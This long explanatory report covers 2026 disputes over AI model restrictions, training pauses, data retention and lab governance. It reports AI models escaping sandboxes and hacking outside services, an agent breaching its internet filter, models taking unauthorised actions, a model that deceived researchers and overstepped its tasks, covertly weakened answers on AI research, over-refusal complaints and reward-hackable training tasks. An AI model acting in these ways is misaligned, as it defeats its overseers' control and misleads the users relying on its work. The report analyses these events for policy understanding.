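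Neither Anthropic nor its customers appear to have published a figure for their losses. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter averaged about $184 million a day. If a tenth of that had depended on Fable 5 and had disappeared for 18 days, Anthropic would have lost about $330 million in sales, equal to a quarter of one per cent of its cash and short-term investments. The real figure was probably lower, because June sales were likely smaller and many customers could use another Claude model.

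Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded their plans between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites *Forbes*. Business customers who pay by use owed nothing for requests they could not send, but they bore the cost of any work the shutdown disrupted.

The longer-term damage is harder to judge. Kahn (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that potential customers had learned it might be unwise to rely on American frontier models for anything essential. He found this view especially common in Europe, and more American companies were discussing open models, which customers can download and run themselves. The best open models came from China, so using them carried political risks too. If many businesses did switch, the effect was not visible in Anthropic's sales, which were higher in the three months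 after Fable 5's return than in the whole first half of the year.

### The terms of the return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by the Sunday after the shutdown, but the first talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July.

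Customers of the three big clouds got access soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board. Integrators' customers didn't always wait longer. GitHub was quicker than the clouds and announced on 1 July, in a post preserved by traeai, that Fable 5 was back in Copilot.

There is no sign that the executives' letter persuaded Lutnick. He credited the negotiations with "significant progress" and pointed to Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security testing. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help them run tests, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. It also added the classifier that blocked the technique Amazon had found.

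Customers got Fable 5 back with a stricter safeguard, which the government had obtained. Many had already complained at launch that the model refused too much. Within days of its return, users reported that it was blocking basic biology questions and more of their coding work. Anthropic promised to try to refine the safeguard over the following weeks to separate real misuse from legitimate requests.

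Anthropic gave way more readily over price. It had originally promised subscribers 14 days of Fable 5 at no extra charge, until 22 June, but the shutdown left them with four. After the model returned, Anthropic offered another seven, which TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out was less than the original promise. Just before those ran out, and after more complaints, Anthropic extended the offer to 12 July, Android Authority reported. That brought the total to 16 days, although for at least the first week back subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

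Customers who fall back on an older model may not have it for long. In June GitHub listed Sonnet 4.6 among the Claude models that still worked. On 31 July GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove Sonnet 4.6 from Copilot on 1 September, along with Opus 4.6 and four other models. GitHub gave about a month's notice, while Anthropic promises its own customers 60 days. Individuals on annual Copilot plans could keep Sonnet 4.6.

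### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued over the seriousness of a jailbreak without an agreed way to measure it. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic proposed four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | Even experts could work much faster |
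| Breadth | It helps with only a few narrow tasks | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. The scale measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, which is how Anthropic had judged the case. But a low score might not have ended the argument in June, because officials who feared that one jailbreak might lead to others could accept the score and still want the model offline while someone checked for them.

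The draft also set no score at which a lab should withdraw a model, although a decision about withdrawal had caused the dispute. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic committed to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity, and these could include withdrawing the model but didn't have to.

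Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are helping to draft the scale, have a reason to prefer low scores because they are resellers and investors. Google also makes competing models. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was not in the first group, which Kahn took as a possible sign of distrust between the two. A scale that independent security researchers could apply would be more credible, and it would give a lab evidence to show customers who suspected that safety was a pretext. Anthropic invited other companies to join and opened a programme through which researchers could report jailbreaks.

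### Hidden limits on AI research

Customers had forced one change to Fable 5 before the shutdown. Anthropic's 319-page system card, which sets out the model's safety tests and restrictions, disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about building frontier AI. The model would not tell users when it did this, although it did tell them when it blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic expected the weaker answers to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

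*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how AI researchers noticed the passage within hours of the release on 9 June. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would support the charge that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back.

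By the next day Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the limits visible, a change also reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic did not remove the limits, and it warned that users might see more false alarms while it adjusted the classifiers.

The critics therefore got the safeguard made visible, but the restriction stayed in place. Visibility still matters to customers, because a company that unknowingly receives a weakened answer may waste days on bad code or blame its own staff. If it knows about the limit, it can try another supplier or ask for an exemption. When Anthropic switches a blocked request to Opus 4.8, the user sees a notice and the reply names the model that wrote it, according to an Anthropic explanation quoted by Constellation Research. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back,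 so one false alarm can affect many answers.

Making a limit visible also weakens safety, because someone trying to get round it can rephrase the request until the notice disappears. If the limit were hidden, they might not realise that the answers were poor on purpose. Anthropic apparently decided that the loss of trust from hiding the limit was worse.

The protest is also a partial exception to the rule that large partners have more influence than scattered users. The best-known critics were individual researchers, and little of Anthropic's revenue could have depended on them. But they had large audiences and a shared complaint, and Anthropic had filed confidentially to list its shares just over a week before. The change they wanted was also small, since making the limits visible affected a tiny share of requests and did not require Anthropic to allow anything it considered dangerous.

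### Thirty days of customers' data

The longest dispute with customers was over their data. Many businesses had used earlier Claude models under zero data retention, which means Anthropic does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Under a new rule for Fable 5, Anthropic would keep both for 30 days and scan them for misuse, including when customers bought the model through a cloud company.

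The rule has a safety purpose. An attacker can divide a job into small, harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. A classifier that checks each request without a record of earlier ones may miss the pattern. Stored data also helps Anthropic notice when someone uses a customer's stolen password, and study new jailbreaks.

For a bank or a law firm, however, the rule meant that another company would hold confidential material. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. Microsoft was selling the model to customers at the time. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned business buyers that safety monitoring and possible government access to their data had become related concerns.

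Some customers supported the rule. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of Anthropic's explanation to customers, includes endorsements from the security chiefs of the software company Databricks and the payments company Stripe, but not the objections. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". It still kept the rule when Fable 5 returned in July.

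The rule changed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that the company had designed with more than 100 businesses, including every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system and a quarter of the hundred largest US companies. Customers would be able to keep the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems would still look for misuse, but they would send warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee would have to read anything.

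Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. They therefore moved through three arrangements in a few months:

| | Fable 5 from June | Interim, from September | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps prompts and answers | Anthropic, for 30 days | Nobody | The customer, in its own cloud account |
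| What Anthropic's systems can check | Patterns over time and across accounts | Requests as they arrive | Patterns over time and across accounts |
| Who follows up a warning from stored data | Anthropic | Nobody, as there is no stored data | The customer's own staff |

Here customers did change the safeguard. Under the new system, they decide what to do about a warning. This has advantages, because a bank's own security team knows whether an odd request came from a thief or from a colleague testing the bank's defences, and the law may bar outsiders from seeing the material. But a company that catches its own employee misusing the model also has reasons to deal with it quietly.

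The interim arrangement weakened the safeguard more, because it let eligible customers use Anthropic's most capable public model without the monitoring that Anthropic had called necessary in June. Anthropic extended the option to Fable 5.2 when it released that model in November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The option is temporary and covers only a customer's internal business applications, though some products built on Claude may offer it to their own eligible customers. Real-time classifiers still check every request, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone abuses it. An attacker may also be unlikely to work from inside a large bank, unless they have stolen its passwords.

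Everyone else remained under the 30-day rule. When GitHub (2026) added Fable 5.1 to Copilot, it told customers that retention was the default and offered zero retention only to eligible enterprises. A theory of dependence would predict this division. Large customers that could plausibly refuse to buy got an exemption and helped design its replacement, while small ones had to accept the rule or use an older model.

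The large customers had leverage beyond their spending. Their regulators and their own clients restricted who could see the data, so Anthropic could not just wait for them to give in. A bank that disliked Anthropic's terms could also move its work to OpenAI, which, according to The Stack, had introduced a similar policy in August. Anthropic held out for nearly three months, then gave up control of the data once it had found a way to keep most of the monitoring. But it let eligible customers go without that monitoring before the replacement was ready.

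## Pausing training and delaying releases

Customers and other companies disputed several restrictions on Fable 5, but no partner of Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have opposed a training pause. Between April and October 2026, the two labs held back a model or interrupted training at least five times. Each time, the products customers already used stayed available.

| Decision | What stopped | What kept running | Length |
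|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | General release | Existing Claude models; Mythos Preview for selected partners | Nine weeks, until Fable 5 |
| OpenAI pauses training, announced 18 August | Some training of its newest models, and its largest planned run | ChatGPT, the API and other research | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses training, announced 31 August | Higher-risk training and some security tests of unreleased models | Claude products and other training | Several weeks; part of it was still on hold at the end of August |
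| OpenAI pauses again, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | ChatGPT and the API | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | A release planned for October | GPT-6 Astra and other models | Permanent |

### A model for selected partners

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it would not release the model to the public. Its reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to dig.watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Only members of Project Glasswing got access. Other customers had to wait until June for Fable 5.

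The restriction did not reduce anyone's existing service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three cloud companies with the most influence over Anthropic, were also Glasswing partners, so they had little reason to object.

From early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Customers had to wait longer for some new features, but they were unlikely to campaign for features they had never seen.

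Anthropic also spent about a month repairing its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. It froze all changes to the training tasks and found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks a model could pass by cheating.

Withholding a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow the lab, because the lab can still use the model for its own research. Anthropic's August risk report describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intended to use only internally, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

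### The pauses of August

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during a security test. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated, Fortune (2026) reported.

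OpenAI was also worried about Astra, a model in development that had not been involved in the attack. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and said it would slow the model's development. It had told the White House voluntarily, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

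On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the wider pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring. In a newsletter that week, OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the pause. OpenAI also expects monitoring to add roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. Over a year, that equals 73 extra days of the same work, so the monitoring could well cost more than the pause. A spokesperson cited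 in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said OpenAI did not plan to pass the expense directly to customers.

OpenAI released the new model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Selected organisations got it first, and paying customers and API developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had not published an earlier target date, so outsiders can't tell how long the safety work delayed the release.

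Microsoft is not known to have objected to the pause, and it had little immediate reason to, because sales of existing products continued. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, criticised OpenAI for watching its agents too loosely, rather than for pausing. He told Fortune that keeping close track of their logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three security tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in another test. Anthropic then suspended outside security tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also stopped training those models on the riskier reinforcement learning tasks.

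In mid-August Anthropic was still saying publicly that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It disclosed the partial pause about two weeks later. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic stopped only some of its training, but a customer or investor who relied on the first would have had a poor idea of what was happening inside the company.

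### A second pause and a cancelled model

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent assigned to search for information found a gap in its sandbox's internet filter and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, as it later confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one.

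OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The pause had started five days before the announcement, although *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) presented it as a response to the disclosure. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again. President Trump, who had been discussing AI safety with China's leader that week, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

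OpenAI released new models to customers while it was pausing work on future ones. It launched the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week of 21 September, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The pause, which lasted under two weeks, evidently did not delay models that were already close to release.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra affected customers' plans more directly. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

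GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without human help, which is what integrators selling AI agents want. They lost a possible improvement but could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode fits the theory's prediction that a good fallback makes stopping easier, though a model that deceives its testers might be hard to sell anyway.

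### What the safety frameworks required

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, applied to Astra before its release. The framework requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capabilities. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have them during development, whether or not it intends to release the model. Forlini describes this as a commitment to pause development while the company works out further protections.

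OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach the Critical level for hacking. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so, and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

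The rule sets no minimum length for a pause. OpenAI decides when its safeguards are sufficient. An internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Customers and cloud partners have no formal say. OpenAI can also revise the requirements if the AI landscape changes dramatically, as long as it discloses the change and does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. If rivals continued development during a long pause, OpenAI's leaders might be tempted to use that exception.

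The halt rule explains only part of what OpenAI did. The August pause also covered training other than Astra's, and Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, had not reached the Critical level. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond its framework, and began rewriting the framework. By 28 September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

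In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In its current policy, quoted by Axios, it argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Six months later, Anthropic stopped some of its training anyway, apparently without waiting for other developers.

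Anthropic reconciles the two by distinguishing company pacing, which means putting safety ahead of speed when they conflict, from industry pacing, which requires coordination with governments and rivals. Pausing some risky training tasks for a few weeks counts as company pacing. The policy gives much less reason to expect a long halt by Anthropic alone.

### Did customers' dependence keep the products running?

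OpenAI had a good safety reason to keep its products available. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running without the safeguards used in the public versions. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If that is right, withdrawing Sol would have disrupted many businesses without making the public much safer.

The danger also extended to a released model, Sol, which customers were already using in August. In a later simulation without the production safeguards, Sol tried to attack systems outside its assigned task in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The public's safety therefore depended on the safeguards around Sol, and the evidence that they were adequate came from OpenAI.

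Safeguards do less to explain why selected partners kept access to Mythos 5. These partners used it without Fable 5's hacking safeguards, and it had taken unauthorised actions in the British test. Anthropic resumed outside tests of unreleased models only with strict isolation and monitoring practices. On 31 August, the partners still had access to Mythos 5, although Anthropic was still developing similar practices for them.

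Anthropic had reasons for treating them differently. Security tests reward persistence and run many thousands of times, so they are unusually likely to provoke this behaviour. The partners were also using Mythos 5 to repair their own software, and losing it could have left flaws open to attackers. Even so, a lab that found it easier to interrupt a tester than a customer would be expected to act in the same order. This case is probably the year's best evidence that customers' dependence affected a lab's choice.

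OpenAI was more willing to inconvenience customers when it launched a new model, Astra. It warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A person using ChatGPT might be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop, so an integrator's product could fail halfway through a job. But customers had not yet built anything around Astra, and those who could not tolerate the interruptions could stay with an older model.

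OpenAI probably kept selling Sol mostly because of its safeguards, but its customers' dependence on the model would also have been a reason to keep selling it. As with Fable 5, the two reasons would lead to different decisions only if the model had a serious fault that safeguards could not contain.

### Decisions that outsiders cannot see

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies that paused. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their summer pauses after much of the work had resumed, so customers had little chance to object in public. A cloud partner could have objected privately without leaving a public record.

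Counting the pauses that happened can't show how often partners prevented one. The five decisions also came from only two companies, and most followed the same run of incidents, so they aren't enough to establish how labs usually behave.

Even the size of a pause is difficult to check. The labs have not said how many machines stood idle or how far their release schedules slipped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in an interview for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In November OpenAI began embedding outside assessors in the company, including the research groups METR and Apollo Research (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they may learn whether a pause was justified without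 learning whether a partner opposed it.

### Rivals, staff and the postponed share sale

Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were each trying to appear more attentive to safety than the other, without slowing down so much that they lost customers. OpenAI has said that its decision to pause training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, and has argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

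Both labs delayed valuable work despite the fear of falling behind, but that fear may have kept the delays short. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted about two weeks each, and it released three new models in September. OpenAI also risked less in August than it knew, because Anthropic had quietly stopped some of its own training. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

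OpenAI could also use machines left idle by a pause to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep capacity for existing ones. It is unclear whether OpenAI used any of its training machines to serve customers during its September pause.

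Employees gave the labs a reason to pause training. More than 1,100 people at several AI companies had signed a letter asking for help to slow development if necessary. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and other senior safety staff, and Freedman thought more researchers would have left without the August pause. In Emerson's terms, a lab depends heavily on researchers it cannot easily replace, and OpenAI could lose a few weeks of training more easily than its safety researchers.

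In September, OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 and said it was prioritizing safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman said the greater focus on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

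If OpenAI postponed its listing mainly for safety, it put off a large financial gain to do so. But waiting may have had other advantages, because investors might have paid less for the shares so soon after the Hugging Face attack, and a prospectus would have had to explain the company's risks in detail. It may also have needed more time to prepare, since Kitson reported in November that OpenAI expected to be ready for a listing in 2027. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI could pause training in September without worrying about a public share price, unlike Anthropic now.

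## Partners in two governance disputes: OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI's leaders could pause training in 2026 without asking Microsoft, just as its board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board did dismiss him, but four days later it agreed to take him back. Anthropic's leaders came under comparable pressure in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to blacklist the company unless it dropped two limits on how the military could use Claude. They kept the limits, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer.

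### Four days in November 2023

A nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI in 2023. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were on the board. The other directors were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. These four dismissed Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

| Date | Events |
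|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and tells Microsoft minutes before the announcement. Brockman and three senior researchers resign. |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors and senior staff press for Altman's return. |
| Sunday 19 November | Talks fail, and the board names Emmett Shear interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman. |
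| Monday 20 November | Most of OpenAI's staff, including Sutskever, sign a letter threatening to follow them. |
| Tuesday 21 November | The board agrees to reinstate Altman, and all but one of the directors who dismissed him leave. |

Fuller accounts of the directors' reasons came later, partly through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. California Insider reported that directors had cited a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman and concerns about safety protocols. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

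The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new directors, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, according to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI has not published the full report.

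On either account, the directors were not trying to withdraw a model or pause its training. The crisis is therefore evidence about whether a board can replace a lab's leader, but only indirect evidence about whether it can stop a dangerous product.

### Microsoft's leverage without a vote

By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, as Quartz (2026) reported from the trial. The investment gave Microsoft no say in who ran the company. OpenAI stated on its website at the time that Microsoft had "no board seat and no control".

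Microsoft's practical position was much stronger, because OpenAI ran only on Azure and Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that much of the investment was in cloud credits. According to Forbes, some investors hoped Microsoft would withhold those credits to pressure the board. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to do so, and cutting off OpenAI's computing would have damaged the investment Microsoft was trying to save.

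Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs instead. He testified in May 2026 that he had tried to reassure Microsoft's customers that their service would continue, according to Courthouse News. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff, The American Bazaar reported. Microsoft would keep its partner if the board gave way, and otherwise it would have many of the people who had built the models as well as a licence to use them.

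OpenAI's customers had less influence. The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that more than 100 of them had contacted Anthropic over the weekend, and that others had approached Google and the Canadian lab Cohere. Contacting a rival didn't commit a customer to switching, and few had an urgent reason to switch because OpenAI's API was still working. The calls did show the board that revenue was at risk. But if Altman had stayed away, customers would probably have taken weeks or months to move, while the staff were threatening to leave within days.

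### Did Microsoft or the employees decide the outcome?

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter. They demanded that the board resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and said they might otherwise join the new Microsoft group. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had positions for everyone. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay.

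The order of events supports the claim that Microsoft was decisive. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft the morning after it made its offer. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to find employers with enough computing power, and most would have lost access to OpenAI's code. California Insider summarized Toner's testimony as saying that Microsoft was a critical, if indirect, player in OpenAI's present configuration.

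But the revolt had begun before Microsoft offered anyone a job. Three senior researchers had resigned on Friday, two days before the offer. The employees also had financial reasons to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Toner later said staff had heard of only two possibilities, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company.

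Nadella also testified that he was "very worried" that OpenAI's employees would all leave, which would have been bad for both companies, according to The American Bazaar. His testimony calls for some caution because Microsoft had a reason to play down its control. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk had accused Microsoft, along with OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. But Nadella had little to gain by inventing the fear, since the jobs he had offered the employees made it easier for them to leave.

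The employees probably had more influence than Microsoft, but Microsoft's job offer made their threat to leave more credible because it made them less dependent on OpenAI, which still needed them. If the staff had stayed loyal to the board, OpenAI could have kept working under Shear, and Microsoft could have done little without breaking its contracts. If Microsoft had stayed out, the staff could still have left for rivals in smaller groups, though the board would have had more time to win some of them back.

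The signatures don't show how many employees would have moved to Microsoft. Signing carried little risk, refusing was conspicuous, and Business Insider later reported that many employees did not want to work there. The directors had to judge the threat without being able to test it. According to Sutskever's deposition in the Musk case, they discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. He also recalled Toner saying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, but the board as a whole did not take that course.

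As concessions to the directors, Altman and Brockman came back without their board seats, D'Angelo stayed on as a director, and Altman accepted an investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after WilmerHale had finished the investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

The Pentagon pressured Anthropic over its policy, not its leadership. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare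 or mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them, and by January 2026 its terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The customer had therefore loosened Anthropic's policy before the dispute became public, and only two restrictions were still contested.

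Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare. He also said that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used the model.

On 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the department or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to the military or as essential to it. An order under the Act would have been the strongest kind of continuity obligation,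 because Anthropic could not have avoided it by giving up the contract.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

### What the designation required of contractors

Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal orders that followed were narrower. They relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

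| Measure | What the government required | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | The district court found that eight civilian agencies had carried it out unlawfully |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors must stop all business with Anthropic | The district court found that he had no authority to order this |
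| Designation under a defence procurement law, 3 March | Contractors must not supply Anthropic's products for national security systems | The district court set it aside |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 3 March | The department and its contractors must keep Claude out of the department's information systems | The appeals court upheld it by two votes to one |

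Suppose a company sells scheduling software to both the army and a hotel chain, and both versions use Claude. The 2018 law would require the company to remove Claude from the army's version. Hegseth's post would also require it to remove Claude from the hotel chain's version and stop its programmers from using Claude to write code. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into all current and future contracts. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on work Claude had already helped produce.

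Anthropic's cloud partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all sell services to the military. If Hegseth's post had been valid and they had obeyed it, they would have had to stop selling Claude and stop supplying Anthropic with computing power. Losing those sales and that computing power might have put Anthropic out of business, although it could easily survive the loss of a $200 million agreement.

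### How the cloud companies and others responded

The cloud companies followed the narrower orders. In early March, Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Department of War. Google and Amazon also kept Claude available for work unrelated to defence. All three did so before any court had ruled. They had invested heavily in Anthropic and had customers who wanted Claude, so their interests favoured the narrower orders.

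Microsoft went further and filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request to temporarily block the government's measures. It took a risk by opposing one of its large customers, though its lawyers could reasonably expect that the Pentagon would not want to lose Microsoft's software as well.

Many others supported Anthropic in the appeals court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary and filings for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* list four technology trade associations, 149 former judges, retired senior officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and a group of investors. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities, even though their employers competed with Anthropic for the Pentagon's business. The government had one outside supporter, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

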